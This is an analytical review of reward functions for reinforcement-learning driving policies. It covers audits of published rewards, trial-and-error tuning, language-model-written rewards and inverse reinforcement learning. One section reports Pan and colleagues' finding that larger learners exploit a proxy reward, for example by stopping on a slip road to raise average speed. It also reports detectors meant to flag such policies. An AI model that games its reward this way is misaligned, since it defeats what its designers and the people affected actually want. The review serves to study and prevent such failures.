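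A car that moves over and comes back incurs this penalty twice, so the penalty isn't the harmless, potential-based kind of shaping. Eight of the focus papers used shaping, and none of them separated it from the true reward or argued that it left the best policy unchanged. Only Jaritz and colleagues discussed a bad effect. They trained a car in a racing game and reported that it took poor lines partly because "the car will always try to remain in the track center".

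A penalty on fuel use can also keep a car from accelerating out of danger. Knox and colleagues answer that people want to save fuel, so if the penalty is weighted correctly, any resulting trade between fuel and safety is worth making. Staying in lane, by contrast, is mostly a means to other things, so a car gains nothing by giving up safety for it.

Whether a reward term counts as shaping or as an outcome depends on the engineer's aim. In the hand-written reward for the braking scene, the target-gap term is shaping if the engineer wants the gap only because it prevents crashes. If short gaps also make passengers uneasy, the gap is partly an outcome. If the aim is a car that drives as people do, how the car drives is the outcome, and the textbook rule gives little guidance.

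### A crash compared with a parked car

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They presumed that all stakeholders would prefer the parked car. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten focus papers, and seven of the nine rewards gave the crash the higher return. One of the seven was the reward for the racing game, which they say should not be judged by road standards.

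Another reward function came from Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka, whose criticisms of imitation learning Zhou and Laval had repeated. Every tenth of a second, the car gains points equal to its speed in metres per second up to 5 m/s, and less above that. It loses 0.1 points each time for the time taken, 10 for a crash and 1 for leaving the lane. Knox and colleagues assumed a 125-metre route at a steady 5 m/s. A completed trip scores 1,225. A car that crashes halfway has collected 612.5 points and ends with 601.5 after the crash and lane penalties, and a car that stays parked until the 50-second limit scores −50.

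The collision penalty cancels the reward from about two-tenths of a second of driving. Knox and colleagues left out discounting, which they regard as an aid to training and not part of the task, but including it wouldn't change the ranking. With Chen and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99 per 0.4-second decision, the crash still scores more than 500 and the parked car about −29.

A completed trip scores twice as much as the crash, so a learner still has a reason to avoid crashing, mainly because a crash stops it from earning more points. The flaw matters when the sensible decision is not to drive, as in thick fog.

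This kind of audit needs only one pair of drives whose ranking people agree on, and it can prove that a particular reward contradicts how people rank them. It can't prove that no correct reward exists, and Knox and colleagues don't claim that it does. For this pair, simply raising the collision penalty from 10 to 662 puts the two drives in the right order.

### How much risk a reward accepts

The repaired reward would still be a bad one. A crash would now score just below staying parked, so setting out would be worthwhile even if nearly every trip ended in a crash. The third check detects this by adding a successful trip and asking how likely success has to be before driving scores as well as staying parked. That probability $p$ solves

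$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Knox and colleagues worked it out for the two rewards that had passed the second check. One, by Isele and colleagues, is for crossing junctions. The car loses 0.01 every 0.2 seconds, loses 10 in a collision and gains 1 for reaching the other side. For a left turn of about 20 metres that takes four seconds, the returns are:

- success: 20 steps at −0.01, plus 1, which makes 0.8;
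- a crash halfway: 10 steps at −0.01, minus 10, which makes −10.1;
- staying parked until the 20-second limit: 100 steps at −0.01, which makes −1.

The indifference point is therefore

$$p = \frac{-1-(-10.1)}{0.8-(-10.1)} = \frac{9.1}{10.9} \approx 0.835$$

At that probability, the car completes about five turns for every crash. Counting the half-turn before the crash, it travels about 5.6 turn lengths, or 0.11 km, per collision. Any policy that crashes less often than once per 0.11 km scores better than staying parked.

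For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far Americans drive between police-reported collisions. None of the nine rewards requires a policy to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even under the most cautious of the nine, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as those teenagers would be good enough to deploy. The comparison is rough, because a left turn is more dangerous than an average 20 metres of road and the figure for drunk teenagers is an estimate, but these details are far too small to explain the shortfall.

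An indifference point doesn't predict how often a trained car will crash, since fewer crashes always score better. But the same numbers show how much safety the car will trade for speed. Under Isele and colleagues' reward, a crash is 10.9 points worse than a success, the same penalty as 218 seconds of delay. The car should therefore accept a one percentage point higher chance of a crash to save a little over two seconds.

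Engineers have a practical reason for keeping collision penalties low. Isele and colleagues would have needed a penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10 to require 2,000 km between collisions, which is close to the estimate for drunk teenagers. With a penalty that large, a beginner that crashes constantly would correctly learn that it should not drive at its current skill level, and it might never move again. Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. Since the final reward is the true one, the temporarily lower penalty doesn't change which policy is best. Knox and colleagues leave it to later research to show that learners can cope with rewards that pass the first three checks.

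### Tuning by trial and error

Researchers from eight of the focus papers described to Knox and colleagues much the same process for designing their rewards. They wrote a weighted sum of terms, trained a car on it, looked at how the car drove, changed the weights or terms, and repeated this until they were satisfied. This may be why the audit found no spectacular loopholes, such as cars driving in circles to collect points for progress, because a designer would have noticed the behavior and changed the reward.

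Knox and colleagues accept trial-and-error reward design in two cases. A designer may tune shaping rewards that are separate from the true reward, or may learn from watching the car that the original idea of good driving was wrong. In other cases, they suspect that the designer fits the reward to one algorithm, one length of training and one set of roads, with unknown effects elsewhere.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested part of this suspicion in a small grid world without cars. The agent scores a point for every step on which it isn't hungry. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function here consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

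Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at the real task. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the rewards again. The rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for perfect agreement and near 0 for none, was between 0.04 and 0.12. When they compared four learning algorithms on 107 rewards, the correlation ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Under one reward, DDQN averaged 232,055 well-fed steps out of a million during training, while A2C averaged 107. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, because each score averaged only ten runs, but the largest differences remained when they repeated those experiments many more times.

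Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, an hour to train the best agent they could. Sixteen of the 30 submitted rewards whose best policy failed at the task in at least one layout of the grid. Among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final choice worked in the easier layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. They call this overfitting, though people who simply chose badly also meet the criterion.

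The participants' reasoning may be the most useful finding for driving. Most of them (83 per cent) chose rewards by judging how good each situation was on its own, but the learner maximises the sum of rewards over time. One participant gave 0.3 for every step spent hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to stand at the water and drink for ever. The same mistake could explain Chen and colleagues' reward, where a collision penalty of 10 looks large beside a speed reward of 5 but is small beside the speed reward accumulated over a hundred steps.

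Tuning a written reward by trial and error can also bring in an element of imitation. If an engineer keeps changing the weights until the car's driving looks right, the engineer's sense of normal driving influences the policy even though no recording of a human does. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose treating a written reward as evidence about what its designer wants, given the situations the designer had in mind, rather than as a definition to follow everywhere. The machine then plans cautiously in new situations where that evidence leaves the designer's wishes unclear. Booth and colleagues regard their results as support for this approach, since many of their participants wrote rewards that worked in some layouts and failed in others.

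Situations in which a reward fails are hard to find because they may not look difficult. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that proposes test environments to the designer, who then revises the reward. In simulations with a known true reward, the method recovered good rewards faster than choosing environments at random or choosing those that looked hardest. In one revealing case, the flawed reward led the automated car to crash on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles.

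### Later reviews of reward terms

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts the terms of published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules. At least seven of the papers it covers were also in Knox and colleagues' sample, so the two reviews are not independent, but the 2024 review includes newer work and discusses the terms individually.

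The simplest safety term is a fixed penalty for any collision, so a bump at walking pace is penalised as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Some designers make the penalty grow with the square of the speed, and others penalise a short time to collision, so that near misses count too. Progress terms often reward speed or distance travelled, but a car can also get these rewards by driving away from its destination. Target speeds, where designers set them, are usually fixed, whatever the traffic or weather. Nine of the papers have no comfort term at all, and two penalise hard braking, which may be necessary for safety.

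Abouelazm and colleagues are most critical of how designers combine the terms. Most papers add them up, so the size of each term acts as its weight. In Isele and colleagues' reward, for example, a collision counts as much as 1,000 time steps. The review is therefore not quite right to say that adding the terms gives none of the objectives priority over another. A better criticism is that designers set the weights without a principled way to choose them, and that the right weights may differ between a motorway and a residential street. None of the rewards in the reviewed papers adapts to its context.

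A strict ranking of the objectives avoids weights, but a car that always put safety before progress would stay parked, because any movement adds some risk. One paper that used a strict ranking therefore gave each objective a threshold, which somebody has to tune by hand. Abouelazm and colleagues favour "rulebooks", in which the designer ranks rules by priority and the car looks for the action that violates them least.

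They also warn that a car stuck behind an obstacle might drive into it because the penalties for waiting eventually exceed the penalty for a collision. Without discounting, that would happen after 200 seconds under Isele and colleagues' reward. With their discount factor of 0.99 applied at every time step, the penalties for waiting forever total only 1 point, so the car would wait. The danger therefore depends on the discount factor and the time limit as well as the reward, and these are among the details most of the focus papers left out.

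It is unclear whether practice has improved since. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes car-following as a relatively simple task with well-defined objectives, for which designers usually build the reward around quantities such as desired speed. This description covers what designers include, but not how much risk is acceptable under their rewards. Finding that out would require repeating the calculations of Knox and colleagues on recent papers.

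*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a better tool for this comparison, a measure of how closely the preferences implied by a reward function agree with a person's own. The measure extends the idea behind the second check beyond a single pair of drives, but according to the paper, it can mislead if people's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe.

### A reward in units of money

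Knox and colleagues suggest avoiding arbitrary weights by expressing every outcome in money. The score for a drive would be the change in expected net profit, summed over everyone it affects. They were surprised by how many outcomes already have a price. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so lowering the risk of a death by one in a million is worth $11.60. If a passenger's time is worth, say, $20 an hour, a two-minute delay costs 67 cents and is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of a death by more than about one in 17 million.

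Such a reward would also count delays to the drivers behind. A car that damped a speed disturbance would be rewarded for the value of the time it saved them, which is the benefit Zhou and Laval wanted from automated cars. The prices would come from studies and official decisions about what people are willing to pay, not from how anyone drives, so the reward could be normative without describing a human driver.

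Several outcomes are still hard to price. Penalties for breaking the law, such as fines, lost time and perhaps prison, leave out the cost to everyone else. Passenger surveys are biased and a nuisance to fill in, and it isn't clear what they should measure. A passenger may be frightened when a car brakes later than expected, even if the braking was safe. Willingness to pay also rises with income, so someone has to decide whether a richer passenger's time should count for more.

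Even progress towards the destination is hard to reward correctly. Suppose one ride service always drops its passengers halfway, while another completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start. The two score equally on the average fraction of the route covered, but Knox and colleagues would choose the second for their own commutes. Valuing a drop-off point correctly would require knowing what the passenger planned to do at the destination. Someone on the way to a chemist for urgent medicine loses far more by being left halfway than someone going there for a snack.

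## Training experiments with hand-written rewards

The sanity checks of Knox and colleagues show which trips a reward favours. Researchers have to train a car on the reward to find out how it will drive. Some cars trained this way match a recorded human driver more closely than a standard car-following model does, but that doesn't by itself show that the reward resembles what the driver wanted.

### A reward for following one car

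Hart, Okhrin and Treiber (2021), in *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning*, wrote a reward whose parameters resemble those of the IDM, which Treiber had helped to create two decades earlier. They didn't want to fit a model to recordings, because such a model copies human driving even where it is suboptimal. Every tenth of a second, their car receives

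$$r_t = r_{\text{safe}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{gap}} + 0.004\,r_{\text{jerk}}$$

The safety term depends on how hard the car would have to brake to avoid the leader. For a car at speed $v$, a leader at speed $v_l$ and a gap $g$, Hart and colleagues define

$$b_{\text{kin}} = \frac{(v-v_l)^2}{g}, \qquad r_{\text{safe}} = -\tanh\left(\frac{b_{\text{kin}}-2}{9}\right)$$

The penalty applies only when the car is closing on its leader and $b_{\text{kin}}$ exceeds 2 m/s², the paper's value for comfortable braking. The 9 is roughly the hardest braking possible on a dry road. A car behind a leader moving at constant speed needs to brake at only half of $b_{\text{kin}}$ as printed, so the penalty starts earlier than the paper's description suggests. The tanh keeps the penalty below 1, which made training more stable.

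The gap term peaks at 1 when the gap is 2 m plus 1.5 seconds of travel, or 24.5 m at 15 m/s. Halving this gap lowers the weighted reward from 0.5 to 0.30, but doubling it lowers the reward only to 0.44. Hart and colleagues made the reward fall slowly at larger gaps so that the car wouldn't rush to catch up with a distant leader. The jerk term is −(jerk / 2 m/s³)², where 2 m/s³ is the most jerk they consider comfortable.

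They write that the weights were "found experimentally" and will be optimised in future studies. This is the trial-and-error design that worried Booth and colleagues. With the default weights, a step at the ideal gap adds 0.5 to the reward, and a jerk of 2 m/s³ subtracts 0.004, less than a hundredth as much. The safety penalty can't exceed 1 per step however near the collision is, so two steps at the ideal gap, or 0.2 seconds of good following, offset a step of the greatest possible danger. None of the three terms penalises the collision itself.

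The jerk term has no upper limit, so even its small weight of 0.004 has a large influence on how abruptly the car brakes in an emergency. If the car goes from no braking to braking at 9 m/s² within a single step, the jerk is 90 m/s³ and the penalty is 8.1, more than the maximum safety penalty summed over eight steps. Spreading the same change over a full second reduces the total jerk penalty to 0.81.

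The car trained behind simulated leaders whose speed varied at random within limits that resemble real driving. Its average reward peaked after about 8,900 episodes of 50 seconds, or roughly 124 hours of simulated driving. It never crashed in the tests. In one test, the leader braked at 9 m/s² to a standstill while the car was following at close to its ideal gap, and the car stopped in time, braking at no more than about 5 m/s².

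Hart and colleagues also put five of these cars in a line, once behind an artificial leader and once behind a recorded one. Acceleration varied less towards the back of the line, although the reward contains no term for string stability. Zhou and colleagues had written in 2021 that nobody seemed to have learned such behaviour for a single automated car. It helps that the ideal gap grows with speed, whereas the linear driver's is fixed. Tests behind two leaders don't prove that the cars would damp every disturbance, and the simulated cars carried out each acceleration instantly, which real cars can't do.

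The trained car also reacts to small speed differences, even though only the safety term in its reward depends on speed difference, and that term is zero unless the car is closing fast. In the earlier braking scene, with a closing speed of 3 m/s and a gap of 50 m, $b_{\text{kin}}$ is 0.18 and there is no safety penalty. Hart and colleagues explain that an early response can keep the car out of danger within its prediction horizon. This horizon is short because their discount factor is 0.95, so a reward two seconds away counts for 36 per cent of an immediate one, and a reward five seconds away for 8 per cent. An observer trying to infer the reward from seeing the car ease off might wrongly conclude that it penalises small speed differences directly.

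A single reward also doesn't describe how the finished car drives. Hart and colleagues trained a second policy for open roads, with a reward that rises with speed up to the desired speed and drops to zero above it. At each moment the car uses whichever policy gives the lower acceleration. The combination works well in their tests, but they didn't train it to maximise either reward or the sum of the two.

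### One driver in Naples

To compare the car with a person, Hart and colleagues used recordings of lines of cars on roads in and around Naples. They fitted the IDM to the driver directly behind the leader by minimising the squared differences between the logarithms of the simulated and recorded gaps. The fit gave a time gap of 0.83 s, a standstill gap of 4.9 m and a desired speed of 33.7 m/s, along with values for acceleration and comfortable braking. They put these five values into the reward, trained a new car behind artificial leaders, and then had the car and the IDM each follow the recorded leader.

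| | Trained car | IDM |
|---|---|---|
| Squared log-gap error (lower is closer to the driver) | 389.10 | 418.05 |
| Accumulated reward | 6,860 | 6,730 |

The trained car was bound to do well on the reward, since it had been trained on it. The IDM had not, but still collected 98 per cent as much reward. Hart and colleagues call it remarkable that the trained car also came closer than the IDM to the human driver's gaps, even though only the IDM had been fitted to match them.

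This result is weak evidence that the reward resembles anything in the driver's mind. The five numbers in the reward came from the same driver whose gaps the car then reproduced, so the test doesn't show that the reward predicts the gaps of a new driver, or even of this driver on another day. The improvement is also small. In one comparison, the typical gap error (the root mean square of the log error) fell by about 3.5 per cent, and Hart and colleagues describe the training process as quite unstable.

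They also weren't trying to describe drivers. In another test with a Naples leader, they compared three trained cars with the three people who had followed it, and found that the cars accelerated less and drove more comfortably. They took this as support for maximising a reward instead of fitting recordings. So they counted closeness to a human driver as a success in one test and departure from human driving as a success in the other. Either aim may be reasonable, but the two results can't both be evidence that a reward describes people.

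A more direct test would be to calculate the human driver's accumulated reward. A total close to 6,860 would mean that the driver was at least nearly optimal under this reward, as the descriptive claim requires. Hart and colleagues report this total only for the trained car and the IDM. Even a high total would need careful interpretation, because the IDM scored 6,730 without maximising the reward.

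### Imitation in the form of a reward

Zhu, Wang and Wang (2019), in *Human-Like Autonomous Car-Following Model with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the same learning algorithm as Hart and colleagues for a different purpose. In one version, their reward at each step depends on the simulated speed $V$ and the speed $V^{\text{obs}}$ that a human driver recorded at the same moment:

$$r_t = \log\left|\frac{V_t - V_t^{\text{obs}}}{V_t^{\text{obs}}}\right|$$

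As printed, this reward rises with the error, but the stated aim is to minimise the disparity, so a minus sign must be missing. With the sign restored, a speed error of 10 per cent earns 2.3 points and an error of 1 per cent earns 4.6. Another version scores the gap in the same way.

This method uses reinforcement learning to imitate, so Zhou and Laval's contrast between imitation and reinforcement learning was too general. Whether a reinforcement learner imitates people depends on what its reward is based on. Here an engineer chose how to measure the error, but the recording determines the right answer at every step.

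Zhu and colleagues argue that their model assumes only that drivers choose actions to maximise future rewards, and that this agrees with psychology and neuroscience. Their results can't support that assumption, because the reward depends on a recording that didn't exist until the drive was over, so no driver could have been maximising it. It explains as little as the similar reward built earlier from the IDM's own accelerations.

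The method imitated human drivers well. Zhu and colleagues took 100 stretches of car-following from each of 20 drivers in Shanghai, 827 minutes in all, and trained a separate model for each driver on 70 of that driver's stretches. The best version used a reward based on speed and allowed for a reaction time of one second. On the other 30 stretches, its average error was 18 per cent for the gap and 5 per cent for speed, lower than the errors of the IDM and of several models fitted directly to the data. These figures somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because they chose among training episodes by the sum of the training and test errors, so the test stretches helped to select the model.

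Zhu and colleagues credit the result to reinforcement learning, which they think learns how drivers make decisions instead of merely fitting data. At least one of the comparisons has a simpler explanation. A conventional neural network with the same structure as the basic version of their model was trained to predict the driver's next acceleration from the recorded situation. When the reinforcement learner chose an acceleration, it changed the speed and gap at the next step, and the reward measured how far the learner had drifted from the recording. Unlike the conventional network, it was therefore trained on the task used in the test. This advantage over behaviour cloning is real, but it doesn't require the driver to have a reward.

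Zhu and colleagues also sorted the 20 drivers into an aggressive group, with an average time gap of 1.73 s, and a conservative group, with an average of 2.28 s. Models of aggressive drivers had an average gap error of 20 per cent on other aggressive drivers and 24 per cent on conservative ones. Models of conservative drivers had an average error of 23 per cent on conservative drivers and 27 per cent on aggressive ones. If people have driving rewards, the rewards or their parameters probably vary from person to person.

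Researchers still use this kind of reward. Liu and He, in *Modeling Human-Like Car-Following Behavior*, scored closeness to the recorded speed with apparently the same formula, again without the minus sign, and added a penalty of 1,000 for a collision. A collision therefore loses as much reward as a speed error of 10 per cent rather than 1 per cent for about 434 steps. They trained cars with GRPO, which compares each attempt with the average of a group and comes from work on mathematical reasoning in language models. Their data were 999 stretches of car-following from a Californian motorway and 354 from trucks in China.

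On the Californian test data, the mean squared error of the GRPO car's gap was 25.7, against 30.0 for the IDM, or typical errors of 5.1 m and 5.5 m. The GRPO car also had the smaller gap error on the truck data, although the IDM matched the trucks' speeds better. But the GRPO car was far less smooth, with an average jerk of 16.07 on the Californian data and 22.22 on the truck data, against 0.06 and 0.02 for the IDM. The reward measures only speed, so a car can stay close to a human speed profile while constantly jerking around it. Liu and He suggest adding terms for jerk and time to collision, so the new reward would combine imitation with rules.

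### The most common gap as the best gap

The other course is to write down what good driving is and use human data only to set the numbers. *A Bibliometric Analysis and Review on Reinforcement Learning for Transportation Applications* (2022) describes a group of studies that moved from imitating drivers to optimising driving directly. One of them is by some of the same researchers as the Shanghai work. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning*, reasoned that people may not drive optimally and may not want their cars to drive as they do. Their reward adds a safety term and an efficiency term and subtracts a comfort term, all with a weight of 1:

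- for safety, the logarithm of the time to collision divided by 7 seconds, when it is below 7 seconds, and zero otherwise;
- for efficiency, the height of a bell-like curve that peaks at a time headway of about 1.3 seconds;
- for comfort, the square of the jerk, divided by 3,600.

The terms have equal weights, so their relative influence depends on how each is scaled. The ideal headway adds about 0.66 to the reward at each step. A jerk of 2 m/s³ subtracts 0.0011, about one six-hundredth as much, because the designers divided the squared jerk by the square of the largest jerk the simulated car could produce. A time to collision of 3.5 seconds subtracts 0.69, slightly more than the ideal headway adds. This penalty grows without limit as a collision approaches, unlike the safety penalty of Hart and colleagues.

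Two parts of the reward come from human data: the 7-second safety limit and the efficiency curve. In 1,341 recorded stretches of car-following, only a tenth of the time-to-collision values were below 7 seconds, so Zhu and colleagues made that the safety limit. The efficiency curve is the distribution of the drivers' headways, so a headway earns more reward the more common it was among people on one stretch of Californian motorway on one afternoon in April 2005.

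Zhu and colleagues mention that Germany recommends a headway of 1.8 seconds and fines drivers for less than 0.9. Their curve gives a reward of 0.47 at 1.8 seconds and 0.48 at 0.89 seconds, so the efficiency term rewards the illegal headway slightly more than the recommended one. The safety term doesn't correct this when both cars travel at the same speed, because the time to collision is then infinite. A headway may be common because people like it, because traffic was heavy, or because they misjudge the danger, and only the first would be a reason to reward it.

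The reward penalised a short time to collision and favoured headways of between 1 and 2 seconds. The trained car kept those headways, and came within 5 seconds of a collision in 8 per cent of the stretches, against 35 per cent for the human drivers. Zhu and colleagues present this as safer and more efficient driving, which it may be. The result shows that the algorithm could satisfy the reward, but not whether a car that does so would crash less often.

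### Traffic rewards and stronger learners

Zhu and colleagues' simpler car-following policies had a single hidden layer of 30 units, and Hart and colleagues' policy had two layers of 32. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied what happens when stronger learners are trained on an imperfect reward. In their traffic simulations, most cars follow the IDM and the learner controls the acceleration of the rest. The researchers chose short commutes and small accelerations as the "true" objective, then trained learners on four proxy rewards that each differ from it in one respect.

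| Proxy | Did the true reward fall as the learner grew stronger? |
|---|---|
| Penalises acceleration too little | No |
| Penalises lane changes too little | Yes |
| Rewards high average speed instead of short commutes | Yes |
| Measures speed only near the merge | Yes |

The third proxy rewards a high average speed, which normally means shorter commutes. On a motorway with a slip road, small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop on the slip road and stay there. Because the cars on the motorway greatly outnumbered the ones waiting, the average speed rose, but the average commute also got longer.

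A made-up example shows how average speed, the proxy, can rise while the average trip gets longer. Suppose 20 cars each have a kilometre to drive, and one of them has to merge from a slip road. If it merges, all 20 travel at 20 m/s and take 50 seconds. If it stops on the slip road, the other 19 travel at 22 m/s, and the average speed of all 20 while it waits is 20.9 m/s. But if it waits ten minutes before driving its kilometre, the average trip takes about 75 seconds.

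In all three cases where the true reward fell, Pan and colleagues found that it dropped at a threshold in network size, where the behaviour changed abruptly. The true reward also fell when they let the learner choose its accelerations more finely in the traffic simulation, though the proxy reward stayed about the same. An engineer could therefore test a reward on a small network, find that it works, and then get worse behaviour from a larger network trained on the same reward. This doesn't show that the reward of Hart and colleagues would fail in the same way, but their tests don't rule it out.

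Checking beforehand that the proxy agrees with the true objective may not help much either. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over simulated runs and found it strongly positive in most of their tasks, including some where learners later exploited the difference between the two. Only the average-speed proxy at the merge had a negative correlation.

They also tried to detect bad policies without the true reward by comparing each policy's actions with those of a small policy that people had judged acceptable. One of the researchers labelled as problematic 7 of 23 policies trained on average speed and 9 of 16 trained on speed near the merge. These aren't estimates of how often rewards fail in practice, because the researchers left out ambiguous cases and had trained the policies to study failures. For the average-speed proxy, the best of the three detectors in their main comparison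 ranked a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one 71 per cent of the time. The other two did so 53 and 55 per cent of the time, and guessing would achieve 50 per cent.

The method treats departure from familiar driving as a warning sign, which reintroduces a little imitation as a safeguard. The usual drawback is that the detectors measure only how far a policy differs from the trusted one, so they could also flag a policy that merges better.

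### Language models as reward designers

A reward function is a short piece of code, so a language model can write one. In *Generating and Evolving Reward Functions for Highway Driving with Large Language Models*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave Claude 3 Haiku the source code of a motorway simulator without its reward function, and told it that the car should drive fast, avoid collisions and preferably keep to the right. The language model wrote several rewards. The researchers trained a car on each, described results such as the collision rate to the language model in words, and asked it to improve the best reward. After five rounds, they compared the cars with one trained on the simulator's original reward, which they call the expert design.

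They report that the average success rate was 22 per cent higher with the generated rewards, over three levels of traffic with 100 test scenarios each. A success means 40 decisions without a collision. Speed and keeping right don't count, although both are part of the task. The original reward makes the car accept some risk of collision to go faster, so a slower car could have a higher success rate while doing worse at the task as a whole.

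The comparison was also uneven. Han and colleagues selected the generated rewards over several rounds using training results such as collision rates, but left the original reward unchanged. An engineer who could revise the original reward five times with the same feedback might well close the gap. The researchers did keep training settings that the original reward's developers had tuned for it, which worked in its favour. The experiment shows that a language model can do the trial-and-error work of reward design, which would save engineers time. It is weaker evidence that the model understands good driving better than engineers do.

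*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) used human preferences to select among reward functions written by GPT-4. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions, and the researchers trained a car on each in a simulated city. Ten people then watched pairs of 30- to 40-second videos, chose the driving they preferred and ticked boxes for what they liked or disliked. The researchers used Elo, the chess rating system, to turn these choices into a score for each reward. GPT-4 then changed one part of a successful reward or combined parts of two, and the process ran for five generations. Training took about 50 hours per car, so 80 cars took about 4,000 hours on graphics processors.

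Elo scores rest on the same assumption about preferences as the earlier result on comparing clips, but here each score applies to a whole way of driving rather than a single step. People liked the driving that the winning reward function produced, but many reward functions lead to the same driving, so the terms GPT-4 happened to write needn't correspond to anything those people value.

Hazra and colleagues scored driving with a hand-written formula based on collisions, speed and distance. The best REvolve car scored 0.84, a car trained on an expert's reward scored 0.65, and people driving in the same simulator averaged 0.90. A version of REvolve that used the hand-written score for selection instead of human judges reached 0.81. Human feedback therefore added 0.03, but the researchers had the resources to run the experiment with only one random seed.

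People then compared the best cars directly with human driving. Human drivers scored 1595 Elo points, REvolve 1534, and REvolve without human judges 1518. By the usual Elo formula, a viewer would prefer the human driver to REvolve about 59 per cent of the time, and REvolve to the version without human judges about 52 per cent. The expert's reward wasn't part of this ranking, so the evidence that it did worse comes from the hand-written score and how long the cars drove before failing.

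Short videos are also a poor way to judge risk. With ten people watching 20 pairs each, a generation involves 400 viewings. If these were spread evenly over 16 cars, each car would be watched for about 15 minutes. A car that crashed once an hour on average would have nearly a four-in-five chance of not crashing in that time. Viewers can see whether a car wanders or brakes late, but they can't feel the jerk or see how often the car would crash over thousands of kilometres.

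One benefit of a written reward is that anyone can read it and look for mistakes. In one example from Hazra and colleagues, GPT-4 sets a collision penalty of 100 under a comment about penalising collisions heavily. A few lines later, it limits the total reward for the step to between −1 and 1, which reduces the penalty to at most 1.

### What makes one reward better than another

A car trained on a reward should score well on that reward, and a designer who keeps the rewards with the lowest collision rates should end up with a low collision rate. A comparison is more informative when its measure played no part in training or selection. The Naples experiment comes close to this, because the trained car matched human gaps better than the IDM did, even though the IDM had been fitted to match them. Similarly, the REvolve car outscored the automatic version on the score used to select the automatic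 version. Both margins were small, and neither experiment has enough runs to show that they would appear again in further runs.

A measure can be independent of the training and still be a bad one. Hazra and colleagues trained cars with the best REvolve reward in a second city with heavier traffic, where a full drive lasted 1,000 steps. Human drivers completed every drive and scored 0.75 on the researchers' hand-written measure. The REvolve car scored nearly as high, at 0.68, but lasted only 135 steps on average before a collision or some other failure ended the drive. The small gap in scores doesn't reflect the large difference between these drives. Because the measure is also hand-written, it can be wrong in the same ways as a reward.

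*Expectation Alignment* (2024) defines a reward as misspecified if the policy the machine derives from it fails to meet the user's expectations, so the test doesn't involve a second score. This failure can happen because the user has mistaken beliefs about the machine or can't work out what the reward will lead to. Someone who expected every car to get through the merge would reject the policy that parks a car on the slip road, however high the average speed. The test only works for behaviour that people have expectations about. Most people could say that a car shouldn't stop on a slip road, but hardly anyone could say how much a car should smooth out the braking of the car ahead for the sake of drivers ten cars back.

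## Rewards inferred from recorded driving

Drivers trade delay against hard braking many times a day, though few could say how much delay they would accept to avoid one hard stop. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer such trade-offs from recorded driving. The researcher picks features, which are numbers that describe a stretch of driving, such as its average squared acceleration, and writes the reward as a weighted sum of them. The researcher then assumes that drivers nearly maximize this reward, and a program searches for the weights that make the recorded driving look nearly optimal.

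### From recordings to weights

Abbeel and Ng's method, known as feature matching, works with averages. For a policy $\pi$, let $\mu(\pi)$ be the expected discounted total of each feature:

$$\mu(\pi) = E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right]$$

Here $\phi(s_t)$ lists the feature values at time $t$. If the weights are $w$, the expected return is $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. A policy that matches the expert's feature totals therefore has the same expected return as the expert for any weights, so the learner doesn't need to know them.

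The program repeatedly finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy tried so far by the widest margin, then trains a new policy on those weights. It stops when no weights of a fixed overall size give the expert a noticeable advantage. The program uses the weights only to find new policies, which is why Abbeel and Ng warned that they may not be the expert's own.

Two people can also match on a feature and still drive differently. A driver who always keeps a headway of 1.5 seconds has the same average as one who spends half the time at 1 second and half at 2. If average headway is the only feature, the method treats them as equivalent.

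In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues proposed a way to choose among the many patterns of driving that match the same averages: take the most random one, the one with maximum entropy. It gives every trajectory $\xi$ (a whole stretch of driving) a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot f(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} e^{\theta\cdot f(\xi')}}$$

The vector $f(\xi)$ holds the trajectory's features and $\theta$ their weights. The sum in the denominator runs over all the trajectories the driver could have taken. The program adjusts $\theta$ to make the recorded trajectories as probable as possible, and the direction of each adjustment is simple:

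$$f(\text{recorded}) - \sum_{\xi'} P(\xi')\,f(\xi')$$

If people in the recordings brake more gently than the model predicts, the weight on hard braking becomes more negative. The weights stop changing when the model's average features equal the recorded ones. Maximum-entropy IRL therefore matches features, as Abbeel and Ng's method does, but unlike that method it allows for imperfect drivers, because it only makes a worse trajectory less probable.

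The denominator is hard to compute because a car can move in infinitely many ways. In *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020) replace it with a sum over sampled trajectories. They keep only samples that don't collide with anything. They generate speeds around the fastest profile the car's physical limits allow, because they believe people tend to drive that way.

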